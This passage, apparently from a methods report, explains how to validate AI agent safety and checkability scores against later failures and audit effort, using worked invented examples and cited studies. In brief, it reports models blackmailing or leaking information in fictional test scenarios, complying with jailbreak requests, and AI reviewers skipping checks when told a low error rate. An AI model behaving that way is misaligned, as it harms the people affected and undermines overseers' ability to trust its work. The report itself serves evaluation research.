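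Wang and colleagues varied this method slightly by ranking the misses again before correlating them. They measured capability as the average of two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. In one comparison, capability correlated 0.60 with success on τ²-bench, a set of customer service tasks. After they adjusted for capability, the correlations between the safety scores and success ranged from −0.23 to +0.19, and none was distinguishable from zero.

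A safety score doesn't have to predict how well an agent handles a refund, so this is a discriminant check, and the lack of a detected link mildly supports the benchmarks. But the study could easily have missed a moderate link, because its minimum detectable effect was about 0.62. For AgentHarm, the interval ran from −0.79 to +0.23. The adjustment may also be incomplete, because two knowledge tests leave out much of what an agent needs, such as skill with tools.

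The clearest positive result came from comparing AgentHarm with a separate jailbreak test, in which models received 50 forbidden requests in each of three jailbreak templates. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm scores and resistance to these jailbreaks across 19 models. They resampled whole developers rather than single models, to allow for similarities within a company, and got an uncertainty interval of 0.17 to 0.97. AgentHarm scores did not correlate with refusing harmless requests (−0.01 across 17 models), which is some evidence that models don't score well on both tests just by refusing everything.

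The result depends partly on which models could run AgentHarm. Two other models had jailbreak scores but no usable AgentHarm results. If both had scored 0.90 on AgentHarm, the correlation would have fallen to 0.46 and its interval would have included zero.

Even a secure correlation of 0.72 would not show that AgentHarm measures safety in general. Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, AgentHarm through tasks and the other through jailbreaks, so they could agree and both miss harm that a model causes without being asked. The correlation is therefore convergent evidence that the two tests measure a similar tendency to comply. For criterion evidence, researchers would need to compare AgentHarm scores with a record of harm, such as investigators' reports on what agents did in real companies, rather than with another test of harmful requests.

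## How does one test whether a score predicts later task failure?

A company that lets AI agents maintain its payroll program might take a high checkability score as a sign that the program is less likely to fail next month. To test this, the company has to score the agents' records, wait, and count the failures. Researchers test college entrance exams the same way, by comparing students' results with their grades a year later.

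Suppose 12 models each complete 50 different software tasks, and an LLM judge gives each of the 600 written records a checkability score. As before, the figures are invented.

### Decisions to make in advance

The company should finish scoring before anyone knows which tasks failed. Otherwise someone could keep adjusting the scoring rule until the failed tasks had low scores, and the adjusted rule might be useless for new tasks. The judge's version and instructions have to stay the same for all 600 records.

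*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that safety scores can also change with an agent's *scaffold*, the software that passes instructions to a model and handles its answers. A simple scaffold that splits up the input and merges the answers led to one more benchmark failure for every 14 cases than using the models directly. A company that validates a score with one scaffold should therefore check it again after switching to another.

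The company also has to define failure. For the payroll program, it might count any crash, wrong payment or reversal of the agent's change. A severity scale could separate a misspelt payslip (1) from a late payment (2) and hundreds of wrong payments (3). The definition should cover awkward cases too, such as a crash during a power cut or an agent that produces no usable output. Unusable output can be common. *Safety, or Just Capability?* found that the share of valid outputs on the InjecAgent benchmark ranged from 38.7% to 100% across models, so it also calculated the scores with every invalid output counted as safe, and then with every one counted as a successful attack.

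The engineers who decide whether a task failed shouldn't know its score, because they might look harder for bugs in work that scored low. They also shouldn't read the agent's record, since they can roughly guess the score from how messy it is. They could work from the incident report and the changed code instead.

Every task needs the same follow-up period. If the company counts failures on 31 March, work from January has had two more months to fail than work from March. A thirty-day period would cover one payroll run but miss a bug that appears only when the program prepares annual tax forms. If someone deletes a program after ten days, the company should record an incomplete follow-up, not a success.

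The unit of analysis depends on what the score describes. Each record has its own checkability score, so the unit here is the task. A refusal rate describes a whole model, so a study of whether refusal rates predict failure would have only 12 data points, one per model, however many tasks the models did. Repeated runs help measure luck. If a model fails the same task in two runs out of five, a single run could easily have shown either a pass or a failure.

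Finally, the company should register its plan, including the main analysis, in a public registry that dates each entry. With three definitions of failure, four follow-up periods and two measures of capability, it could run 24 analyses. If these were independent and the score did not predict failure, there would be a 71% chance that at least one would look significant at the 5% level. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the real chance would be lower, but still well above 5%.

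Private notes are weaker protection. *Safety, or Just Capability?* recorded its hypotheses in private notes before each stage of data collection, but nobody independently timestamped the notes, and later stages were planned after earlier results were known. The paper therefore describes all its analyses as exploratory.

### A model of 600 tasks

The simplest analysis compares how often tasks with high and low scores fail. But weaker models may write worse records and also make more mistakes, and a hard task may be difficult both to do and to document. Assigning tasks to models at random prevents one model from getting all the hard ones. A *logistic model*, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, can then estimate what the score adds when capability and difficulty stay the same:

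log(p / (1 − p)) = −2.4 − 0.25 × score − 0.5 × capability + 0.6 × difficulty + u.

Here p is the probability that a task fails. The score is in units of ten points above or below 60. Capability is in standard deviations above or below the models' average. Difficulty is in levels above or below 3 on a five-level scale, which engineers apply before the work starts. The last term, u, varies by model and allows for models that fail more or less often than their capability would predict.

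For an average model (with u at 0) and a task of difficulty 3, the predicted risk of failure is 13% for a record that scores 40 and 5% for one that scores 80. At difficulty 5, the risks are 33% and 15%. Each extra ten points lowers the odds of failure by about 22%.

That coefficient can mix differences in average score between models with differences in score among one model's records. To separate these, the company can enter each model's average score and each record's distance from that average as two predictors. It needs the coefficient for the distance to decide which records to check, and the coefficient for the average to decide which model to buy, though the latter is based on only 12 models.

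The 600 tasks also contain less information than 600 independent ones. Suppose the intraclass correlation is 0.1, meaning that differences between models account for 10% of the variation in failure. The formula for correlated experts applies to tasks too, so for estimating the overall failure rate the study is worth about

600 / (1 + (50 − 1) × 0.1) = 600 / 5.9 = 102 independent tasks.

Giving each model more tasks would barely help. Running 500 tasks on each of the 12 models would produce 6,000 results, equivalent to about 118 independent ones, and 12 models could never provide the equivalent of more than 120, however many tasks they ran. Running 10 tasks on each of 60 models would keep the total at 600 but provide the equivalent of about 316 independent results.

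The loss is just as large for the capability coefficient, because capability doesn't vary within a model, but it is smaller for the checkability score, which varies from record to record. If the company left out the term for each model and treated all 600 tasks as independent, its confidence intervals would usually be too narrow.

### How good are the predictions?

To get the predicted risks in the table below, the company leaves out each of the 12 models in turn, fits the logistic regression to the other 11, and predicts the omitted model's failures with u set to 0.

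| Checkability score | Tasks | Average predicted risk | Failures | Actual failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–39 | 120 | 16% | 24 | 20% |
| 40–69 | 300 | 10% | 30 | 10% |
| 70–100 | 180 | 6% | 6 | 3% |

*Discrimination* is how well a score separates the tasks that fail from those that don't. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure is scored as riskier than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. For the three score bands in the table, it is 0.67, so the score is informative but often wrong.

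*Calibration* is how well the predicted risks match the actual failure rates. The predictions imply the correct total of 60 failures, but they are too low for the worst records and too high for the best. With only 60 failures, chance could explain both gaps. Calibration can get worse while discrimination stays the same. If an update to the payroll system doubled every task's risk of failure, the tasks would still be ranked correctly by risk, but every prediction would be half what it should be.

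To test incremental validity, the company fits the model with and without the score and compares the predictions. Suppose it has enough reviewers to check 100 of the 600 records. The 100 tasks predicted to be riskiest include 24 of the 60 failures when the model uses only capability and difficulty, and 30 when it also uses the checkability score. Finding six more failures with the same amount of reviewing may make the score worthwhile, but the company should also compare it with information that is easier to get, such as whether the agent's code passed its automatic tests. If the company could have found the same six failures using the test results, it doesn't need the score.

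A score can have incremental validity even if what it measures doesn't cause success. For example, careful agents might write clearer records and also make fewer mistakes. If a developer trained a careless agent to write clearer records, its score would rise, but it would still introduce payroll bugs.

### Correcting for noise and selection

Researchers often report a single correlation between a score and an outcome. As with two noisy benchmarks, unreliable measures make it too low. If the checkability score has a reliability of 0.8 and the engineers' severity ratings have one of only 0.5, the most the company should expect to observe is

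√(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.63.

An observed correlation of 0.30 (with the sign reversed, so that positive means better records go with milder failures) would therefore suggest a true correlation of 0.30/0.63, or 0.47. This adjustment, called the *correction for attenuation*, assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated to each other and to the true values. If the LLM judge and the engineers were both too generous to agents that write confidently, some of the 0.30 would come from that shared error, and the correction would magnify that part too.

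The figure of 0.47 also applies only to perfect measurements, which the company will never have. Because the company will have to use the noisy score, it should judge that score's usefulness by correcting only for the noise in the severity ratings, which gives 0.30/√0.5, or about 0.42.

Both corrections require an estimate of reliability. Caban found that 26 of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters.

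Selection can lower a correlation as well. A college that admits only students with high exam results can't see how the others would have done, and the small differences among those it admits may predict little. Suppose a company releases only the models with the best average checkability scores. The scores have a standard deviation of 15 among all candidates and 9 among the released models, and their correlation with later success among the released models is 0.30. With k = 15/9, the *correction for range restriction* is

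0.30k / √(1 − 0.30² + 0.30²k²) = 0.50 / 1.077 = 0.46.

The formula assumes that the company selected models on the score alone, that the relation between score and success is a straight line, and that success varies equally around that line at every score. If the company also rejected models for leaking passwords in an earlier test, the true figure could be higher or lower than 0.46. The company also has to assume that the line continues down to the rejected models, whose work nobody has observed. It could check this by running a few of them on the same tasks in a copy of the payroll system.

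Neither correction adds any evidence. If the correlation of 0.30 came from 12 released models, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.33 to 0.75, and correcting for range restriction would widen it to about −0.50 to 0.88. A careful report would give the uncorrected figure first, then the corrected one with its assumptions.

### Failures that are rare or never happen

Even if none of the 600 tasks fails, the true failure rate may still be above zero. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate p at which n independent tasks would have only a 5% chance of all succeeding. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n. For 600 independent tasks, the limit is 0.5%, or 50 failures in 10,000 tasks. If the 600 tasks provided only as much information as 102 independent ones, the limit would be about 3%.

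A study also can't test whether a score predicts failure if no failures occur. If one task in 1,000 leads to a serious failure, the company would need about 30,000 tasks to see 30 serious failures. It could also count minor failures, but a minor failure, such as bad spelling on a payslip, may have different causes from a serious one, such as paying the wrong people.

A *case-control study* often requires scoring fewer records. The company takes all 30 serious failures from its logs, adds a random sample of 120 successful tasks and scores only those 150 records. The score's coefficient in a logistic model is still meaningful, but the predicted risks need rescaling because 20% of the sampled tasks failed, compared with 0.1% of all tasks.

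Acting on the score during the study can also hide its predictive value. Suppose that, without review, 100 low-scoring tasks would lead to 20 failures and 100 high-scoring tasks would lead to five. A company sends only the low-scoring records to reviewers, who find and fix the bugs behind 15 of the 20 expected failures. Each group then has five failures, and the score appears to predict nothing. If the company looks only at those failures, it might abandon a score that helped it prevent 15 others.

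The company could avoid this by keeping the scores secret until the follow-up ends. If that is too risky, it could choose at random which low-scoring records to send for review, and use the others to estimate what happens without review. Random selection would also show how many failures the reviews prevent, which the company needs to know before it pays for them. Counting every bug that reviewers fix as a failure is a worse solution, unless they check the high-scoring records just as carefully. Otherwise they will find more bugs in the low-scoring records partly because they looked harder there.

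### Predicting errors on unseen questions

Most studies that predict failure have tried to predict whether a model will answer a test question correctly. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, did this for 15 language models and 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Another model, GPT-4o, rated each question on 18 scales that run from 0 to 5 or more. Most of the scales measure demands on a model, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. A 19th rating covered how hard the answer would be to guess. For each of the 15 models, the researchers then trained an *assessor*, a program that predicted from the 19 ratings whether the model would get a question right.

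They compared it with two assessors that worked from the text of the question. One was a fine-tuned language model, and the other used *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of words. The table gives average AUROCs, weighted toward the more accurate models.

| Held back from training | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual questions | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
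| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The demand ratings predicted no better than the fine-tuned model on familiar material, but they predicted better on new benchmarks, where the embeddings did no better than guessing. The demand-based assessor's average calibration error was also low, at about 1 percentage point on familiar material and 4 on new benchmarks.

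Discrimination and calibration need separate checks, as the results for single models illustrate. On new benchmarks, the assessor's predictions for OpenAI's o1 had a lower calibration error than its predictions for GPT-4o (1.5 points vs. 5.8), but also a lower AUROC (0.71 vs. 0.83). The assessor was better at estimating how many questions o1 would get wrong than at identifying which ones.

*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (2026), by the same researchers, gives an example of why the ratings help. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 answered 90.5% of questions correctly on one maths benchmark, GSM8K, and 13.3% on another, OlymMATH Hard. Nobody would expect this gap from the label "mathematical reasoning". On the researchers' scales, the model's abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5.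 Typical GSM8K questions demand levels of 2, 1 and 0 respectively, while those in OlymMATH Hard demand around 4 and sometimes 5.

*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) had less success with assessors that used only the question's text. It combined 41 language models with four kinds of embedding and three statistical methods, giving 492 model-assessor pairs. On held-back questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, most pairs did close to no better than guessing, and only a few reached an AUROC near 0.7. Predictions were worse on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles that the assessors had not seen in training.

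The gap between the two studies may be partly due to their mix of questions. Zhou and colleagues combined 20 benchmarks that varied widely in difficulty, so an assessor could do well partly by recognising which benchmark a question came from. That would also explain why their embeddings assessor dropped from 0.81 to 0.48 on unseen benchmarks. PredictaBoard's main test used a single benchmark, where that shortcut is less useful.

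PredictaBoard also measures how much work can be left to a model at an acceptable error rate, which is closer to what a company needs to decide. Suppose a model gets 75 of 100 questions right. If an assessor sets aside 40 questions for a person to answer, and these include 20 of the 25 the model would get wrong, the model answers the other 60 with five errors. Its error rate falls from 25% to about 8%. In PredictaBoard's results, the share of questions that assessors could leave to a model dropped sharply when the required accuracy rose from 80% to 90%. The best pair of model and assessor at one required accuracy was not always the best at another. A company that used checkability scores to decide which work to review could plot the same trade-off.

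In his master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) predicted models' average scores on whole sets of questions. He had results for 4,395 models on 19 sets from BIG-Bench Hard. For each set, he estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18 and used the lowest-scoring 80% of models to learn how those capabilities related to scores on the held-back set. He then predicted the scores of the top 20% on that set. Predicting the strongest models' scores from those of weaker models is a demanding test, and it resembles what a company does when it tries to anticipate a new model's performance.

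Kearns compared his method, which separates capability from model size and measurement error, with an existing method that does not. His average squared error was 1.156, against 1.473 for the existing method and 3.561 for predictions from size alone. The evidence for his claim of better generalisation is weak. His method had the lower error on only 12 of the 19 sets, and about 70% of the average improvement came from one set, which tested working out when events happened. He reports a p-value of 0.637 for the difference, using a test that treats the two lists of errors as unrelated, although both methods predicted the same 19 sets. A paired test on his published figures gives a p-value of about 0.18, which is still not significant.

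All three studies test capability measures, not safety scores. They also predict existing results that the researchers had set aside. That is a fair test of whether a method works on unfamiliar questions, but it can't show what happens when users, tools or the model itself change after scoring.

### Has anyone tested a safety score this way?

The closest work to a safety study concerns *propensities*, meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a model that communicates well but rarely manipulates people, and so is less likely to succeed at persuasion. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes an experiment suited to testing incremental validity. Researchers trained one assessor on the 18 demand levels from Zhou and colleagues' scales and another on the same levels plus estimated propensities,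 then compared their predictions. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* concludes that propensities are essential for predicting success on tasks that depend on both capabilities and propensities. But the questions in the experiment came from sources such as the SAT and the LSAT, a law school admission test, so the assessors were predicting correct exam answers, which is very different from predicting whether a model will harm someone.

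*Safety, or Just Capability?* used an outcome closer to harm, which was whether models blackmailed someone or leaked information in fictional scenarios. More capable models tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks, but they did better at customer service tasks (0.60). Adjusting for capability could therefore raise a safety score's correlation with one outcome and lower it with another, so a single adjusted figure can't represent "failure" in general. The link between recognising unsafe behaviour on R-Judge and avoiding blackmail or leaks weakened from 0.41 with 18 models to 0.23 with 25. Even the lower figure comes from an exploratory analysis and needs testing on new models.

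Very small studies can produce high correlations by chance. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) introduces MedCheck, a score for how much evidence supports the validity of a medical benchmark. In an exploratory analysis, MedCheck scores correlated at 0.970 with the benchmarks' sensitivity to clinical safety problems. The p-value was 0.156, which for a correlation that high implies only three benchmarks. The paper also reports a perfect rank correlation with a p-value of 0.000, but two unrelated measures would put three benchmarks in the same order one time in six. The paper states that MedCheck needs independent validation, including with real clinical outcomes, before anyone treats its scores as predictive.

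A search of preprints found no prospective study of a safety score, which would score AI systems first and then compare the scores with the systems' failures on later tasks. The search did not cover news reports or other websites, and companies may have done such studies without publishing them.

A company with old logs could have an LLM judge score last year's records without seeing what happened next, then compare the scores with failures that engineers had already reported. This would be weaker than a prospective study, because engineers may have edited some records after a failure, and nobody would have looked for failures equally carefully in every task. Also, if the company kept detailed logs only for work that went wrong, failed tasks would score higher on checkability, and a high score would appear to predict failure.

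## How does one test whether a score predicts audit effort?

A checkability score may predict how much work a reviewer needs to check payroll changes, even if it can't predict which changes will fail. Timing the auditors isn't enough to test this, because a short review can mean either that the record was easy to check or that nobody really checked it.

### Why minutes are not enough

Suppose the company plants one error in each of 80 records, 40 with high scores and 40 with low ones. An auditor searches each record until she finds the error or decides there is none.

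| | High-scoring records | Low-scoring records |
|---|---|---|
| Errors planted | 40 | 40 |
| Errors found | 30 | 12 |
| Total minutes spent | 300 | 240 |
| Minutes per review | 7.5 | 6 |
| Minutes per error found | 10 | 20 |

The low-scoring records were harder to audit. Auditors missed 28 of the 40 errors in them, and each error they did find took twice as much searching. These records looked easier when measured by minutes per review because the auditors gave up on them sooner.

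Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calls measuring only time the "stopwatch view" and argues for a "ledger view", which also counts the errors that get through. One of Lijo's examples is an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave management consultants a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and an overview of prompting took 26.2 minutes, but only 60.0% were right. They saved 11.5 minutes but made 0.245 more errors per task, so the AI saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer later took less than 11.5/0.245, or 47 minutes. Lijo calls this figure the *break-even defect cost*. The same calculation works for audits, although the consultants were doing a task rather than auditing one.

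The company should therefore record several outcomes:

- *Active minutes* are the time an auditor spends on the record and its evidence, without breaks or waiting.
- *Steps checked* are the actions and claims that she compares with evidence.
- *Corrections made* are the changes she asks for, including false alarms.
- *Cost per failure found* is the total auditing time divided by the number of real failures found.

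Elapsed time is a poor substitute for the minutes a reviewer actively spends, because it includes time when no one is working, such as a weekend a code change spends waiting for a reviewer. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) used information available at submission to predict how reviewers would handle code changes proposed by people and AI agents. This information predicted acceptance well, but only modestly explained the number of comments or the time until a change was merged. The paper suggests that reviewers' availability and each project's workflow matter a lot.

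Comparing the number of steps in a record with the time spent reviewing it can show that a review was too quick to have covered the whole record. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two annotators checked 20 records of AI agents' research, each with about 155 actions and 286 claims. One pass through all 20 took 25 to 50 hours, or 10 to 20 seconds per action or claim. At that pace, someone who approves such a record after five minutes can have checked at most about 30 of its 441 actions and claims.

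Even active minutes don't measure mental effort. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, note that researchers might spend less time on a task but think harder when reviewing AI output. They also propose recording whether each defect was found during review, after review or in production, which would show how much the reviewers missed.

### Setting up the study

The company could have 20 auditors review 60 records, with four auditors per record and 12 records per auditor. With several auditors per record, the company can tell whether an audit took long because of the auditor or the record. The company should assign records at random, or the fastest auditors might get the best ones. It should also randomize the order in which each auditor reviews them, because auditors speed up with practice and slow down when tired.

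Auditors shouldn't see the scores. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), human reviewers could see the automatic labels they were checking. For 67 of 90 agent records, the reviewer confirmed all the labels in one step instead of answering each question separately, which the paper says favours agreement. Similarly, an auditor who sees a checkability score of 90 might skim the record. Even random scores would then appear to predict shorter reviews.

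Planted errors are useful because nobody knows how many natural errors a record contains. They should resemble the agents' real mistakes, such as a test result that doesn't match its file. The company should use the same mix of errors in high- and low-scoring records, because some types are easier to catch than others. In Lijo's experiment, AI reviewers caught 89% of wrong figures copied from another company, which left a visible duplicate, but only 44% to 67% of other kinds of error. The company should also leave some records clean to measure false alarms. If most records contain errors, auditors may be more alert than they would be at work. Lijo cites research on visual search in which people often missed rare items.

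Better still, the company could write two records of the same work, one with links from each claim to its evidence and one without, and plant the same error in both. Each auditor would review only one version. If auditors found the error faster in the version with links, an easier task couldn't explain the difference.

Auditors also need the same time limit, and the company has to record which reviews reached it, because a review cut off at 60 minutes would have taken longer to finish.

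The 240 reviews would take 300 to 600 hours at the pace of the two annotators, and the study might detect only large differences. Lijo calculates that a study of 246 programming tasks by 16 developers could reliably detect a difference in time of about 25%, and that detecting a 10% difference would take about 1,350 tasks. Audit times may vary more or less than programming times, so the company should run a small pilot first.

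### Analysing the times

Review times are usually skewed, with many short reviews and a few very long ones, so researchers often analyse their logarithms. An invented model for the 240 reviews is

log(minutes) = 3.0 − 0.08 × score + auditor + record + error.

The score is again measured from 60 in units of ten points. The auditor term accounts for some people working faster than others, and the record term accounts for some records taking everyone longer for reasons unrelated to the score. The record term also prevents four reviews of one record from counting as four independent tests of the score. For an average auditor and record, the typical review takes 24 minutes at a score of 40 and 17 minutes at a score of 80.

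The company should fit a second model, with the same terms, for whether the auditor found the planted error. If auditors spend less time on high-scoring records and find the planted errors in them at least as often, the score predicts lower effort. If they are faster but miss more errors, the company has to decide how many minutes saved would justify one missed error.

A model of log time estimates the proportional change in the time a typical review takes, which may differ from the change in total hours. Suppose two low-scoring records take 10 and 100 minutes to review, and two high-scoring ones take 5 and 150. The geometric mean, which a log model estimates, is 13% lower for the high-scoring pair, but the total is 41% higher. Lijo found a smaller discrepancy in data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Allowing developers to use AI tools increased their time by 19% in a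 model of log time and by 24% in a model of average time. A company that pays auditors by the hour should report the change in average time.

#### Unfinished reviews

Dropping reviews that reached the 60-minute limit would make difficult records look easier, and counting them as 60 minutes would understate how long they needed. *Survival methods*, which medical researchers developed for patients who are still alive when a study ends, treat each of these reviews as needing at least 60 minutes.

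They can also estimate how long it takes to find an error. In the simplest version, an auditor who is still looking has the same chance of finding the error in every minute. The probability of finding it within V minutes is then

1 − e^(−V/κ),

where κ is the average time needed to find it. The estimate of κ is the total time spent searching divided by the number of errors found, which in the invented table is 10 minutes for high-scoring records and 20 for low-scoring ones. An auditor who searched for ten minutes would find the error 63% of the time in a high-scoring record and 39% of the time in a low-scoring one.

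The chance of finding an error is often not the same every minute, since an auditor who has missed an error once may keep missing it. More flexible survival methods don't assume a constant chance, but the company still has to treat an auditor who approves a faulty record differently from one who runs out of time, because the first has stopped looking while the second might have found the error a minute later. A simple solution is to plot the share of planted errors found by each minute and count an approved error as never found.

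#### Why a better record can take longer to review

Lijo uses the same formula to work out how long a sensible reviewer would check. Suppose a share q of records contain an error, which costs c minutes if it gets through and R minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it. The reviewer should stop when another minute of checking would save less than a minute on average, which happens at

V = κ × log(q(c − R)/κ),

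or straight away if the logarithm is negative. With Lijo's example values of c = 600 and R = 10, suppose better records halve κ from 5 minutes to 2.5:

| Records with an error | Best review time, κ = 5 | Best review time, κ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 7.9 minutes |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

Easier checking shortens the review when errors are common but lengthens it when they are rare, because the reviewer then barely checks the old records and finds the new ones worth checking properly. In both rows, the share of records with an undetected error falls from 0.85% to 0.42%. A company that looked only at minutes would wrongly conclude from the second row that the better records had made auditing harder.

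The model assumes that reviewers know the error rate and the costs, which real auditors rarely do. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that a valid checkability score must correlate negatively with review time.

### What it costs to find a failure

The company may also want to use the score to choose which work to audit. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tasks failed. Auditing the 200 tasks with the lowest checkability scores finds 30 failures, and auditing a random 200 finds 10. If each audit takes 12 minutes, both plans take 2,400 minutes, which is 80 minutes per failure found with the score and 240 without it.

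But low-scoring records may take longer to audit. If they take 18 minutes each and the average over all tasks is still 12, auditing the lowest 200 takes 3,600 minutes, or 120 minutes per failure found. Using the score then halves the audit time per failure instead of cutting it by two-thirds.

That comparison also allows more time for the audit guided by the score than for the random audit. *Toward a consistent performance evaluation for defect prediction models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) recommends comparing methods at the same inspection effort. In 2,400 minutes, the company could audit 133 of the 200 low-scoring records. If it picked them at random, it would find about 20 failures, compared with 10 from the random audit of all tasks.

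The example so far assumes that auditors recognise every failure they look at. Suppose they catch only 60% of the failures in low-scoring records, because the evidence is missing, and 90% of those in other records. They then find 18 failures in the audit of low-scoring records, at an average of 200 minutes per failure found. About six of the ten failures in the random sample would also be in low-scoring records, so auditors find 7.2 of the ten on average, at 333 minutes each. The score still helps, but less than the original figures suggested.

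Chance also affects the result. A random sample of 200 tasks would usually include between 5 and 15 failures, so at 12 minutes per task, one random audit could take anywhere from 160 to 480 minutes per failure. Repeating the comparison on several batches would give a steadier estimate.

Whether either plan is worthwhile depends on how much time catching a failure early saves. Suppose a payroll bug takes 200 minutes longer to fix after payday than before. Auditing the low-scoring records then saves time overall, because it takes 120 minutes per failure found, but a random audit doesn't, because it takes 240.

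### What happens when people review AI work

The following studies show how reviewers' time and accuracy change when they are given different material or information. None of the studies gave records a checkability score and then compared it with auditors' effort.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people checking the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. With the original display, participants often missed small errors. When they used the agent to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, 10 of 12 completed attempts ended with the wrong answer.

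The researchers then designed a display that sets out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it with 12 people. They report the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. With the display, participants found errors faster (−0.65), but their accuracy barely changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). All three figures are imprecise because the sample was so small. Still, a company that measured only time would have counted the display as a clear success.

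In earlier tests, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. The checkability score gives 25 points for listing the agent's actions, but a tidy list could reassure auditors without helping them find errors.

Other studies measure errors well but can't show how much effort it takes to find them. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, planted errors in scientific work by their own AI system. Some people reviewed the work with an "audit agent", an AI model that can search the system's full logs, and others had only the paper and code. The first group's findings matched planted errors at nine times the rate of the second group's. The difference could come from the logs, the agent's help or both. Estimating the effort per error found would also require each group's active minutes.

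Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, compared two ways of using AI for social science research. Critical failures occurred in 72 of 100 runs without human checks and in 16 of 100 runs where a person had to approve the work at three points. The second version also replaced AI-written data analysis with fixed programs, so the human checks can't explain the whole drop. Zhu and colleagues did not measure the reviewers' time. The second version would have required 36 minutes of review per failure avoided if the checks took 20 minutes per run, and about nine hours if they took five hours per run.

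#### Corrections without review times

Kang and Zhang (2026), in *KnowBench*, measure effort by what a reviewer changes. An AI system drafts a medical note, a clinician edits and signs it, and the score is

effort reduction = amount of drafted text the clinician keeps / amount of text drafted.

Clinicians kept 97.99% of the draft text across more than a million signed notes. That may be because the drafts were good, but a clinician who signed every note without reading it would score 100%.

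Kang and Zhang recognise this and propose pairing the score with active review time. If clinicians keep nearly everything and spend almost no time reviewing, that suggests rubber-stamping. The check is sensible, but they publish no review times. They also withhold the share of drafts that clinicians signed and the share of each final note that the AI wrote. Some of the text was carried over from earlier visits, and clinicians don't always read such text. Kang and Zhang both work for Knowtex, which sells the system, so outsiders have particular reason to want the missing figures. Without them, the 97.99% score measures how much text survived but provides little evidence about effort.

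#### Reviewers with a false error rate

Lijo tested what happens when reviewers are wrong about how reliable a draft is. The reviewers were copies of an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each checked a financial brief with nine figures and could look up the correct figures in company filings. Under the instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each undetected error as 10 hours.

In the main comparison, 30% of the drafts contained an error. When the instructions gave the true rate, all 40 reviews included at least one lookup and no errors got through. When they gave a false rate of 3%, 29 of 40 reviews included no lookups, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Using the stated time values, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but led to a loss of 135 minutes from undetected errors.

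Skipping the check was reasonable given what the reviewers had been told. At an error rate of 3%, skipping it loses an expected 0.03 × 600, or 18 minutes, while looking up all nine figures takes 27 minutes. Every reviewer that looked up a line exposing the wrong figure corrected it. Adding a warning to treat the 3% as unverified hardly helped, since in 26 of 40 reviews the reviewer called the rate unverified and then checked nothing.

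The experiment is good evidence that a reassuring score can make this AI model check less, which is another reason to hide scores during a validation study. It is weak evidence about human auditors, who might distrust the score or check out of habit. The instructions also set how many minutes each check counted for, so the experiment did not measure how long reviewing takes.

### Code size as a stand-in for effort

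Software engineers have long had a similar measurement problem. Defect prediction models rank a program's files or changes by how likely they are to contain a bug, so reviewers can start with the riskiest. To compare these models fairly, researchers need to know how much inspection each ranking requires. Shihab, Kamei and colleagues (2013) explain in *Is lines of code a good measure of effort in effort-aware models?* that developers typically don't record the effort they spent on past bugs, so researchers use approximations such as the number of lines of code.

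One common measure, which *Feature Sets in Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* (2022) traces to Kamei and colleagues, is the share of defects that reviewers would find by inspecting 20% of the lines of code. *Improving classifier-based effort-aware software defect prediction by reducing ranking errors* (2024) cites a model that found 35% of defects with 20% of the effort, where effort is measured in lines rather than working hours. The 20% cutoff is arbitrary, and *Revisiting Unsupervised Learning for Defect Prediction* (2017) acknowledges that there is "nothing magical" about it.

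Suppose a program has 10,000 lines, so the budget is 2,000 lines. A reviewer could use it on 40 files of 50 lines or two files of 1,000. If she needs five minutes to understand what each file does and another minute for every 100 lines, the small files take 220 minutes and the large ones 30. The measure counts both as equal effort, so it overrates any model that ranks small files first.

The usual assumption is that effort is proportional to lines of code, according to *Critical Considerations on Effort-aware Software Defect Prediction Metrics* (Lavazza, Rotoloni and Morasca, 2025). Researchers have disputed this since at least 2010, when Mende and Koschke suggested that other features of code might track effort better. According to Lavazza and colleagues, Shihab and colleagues later found that complexity measures correlated with effort better than lines of code did, and advised against assuming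 that size is a good measure of effort.

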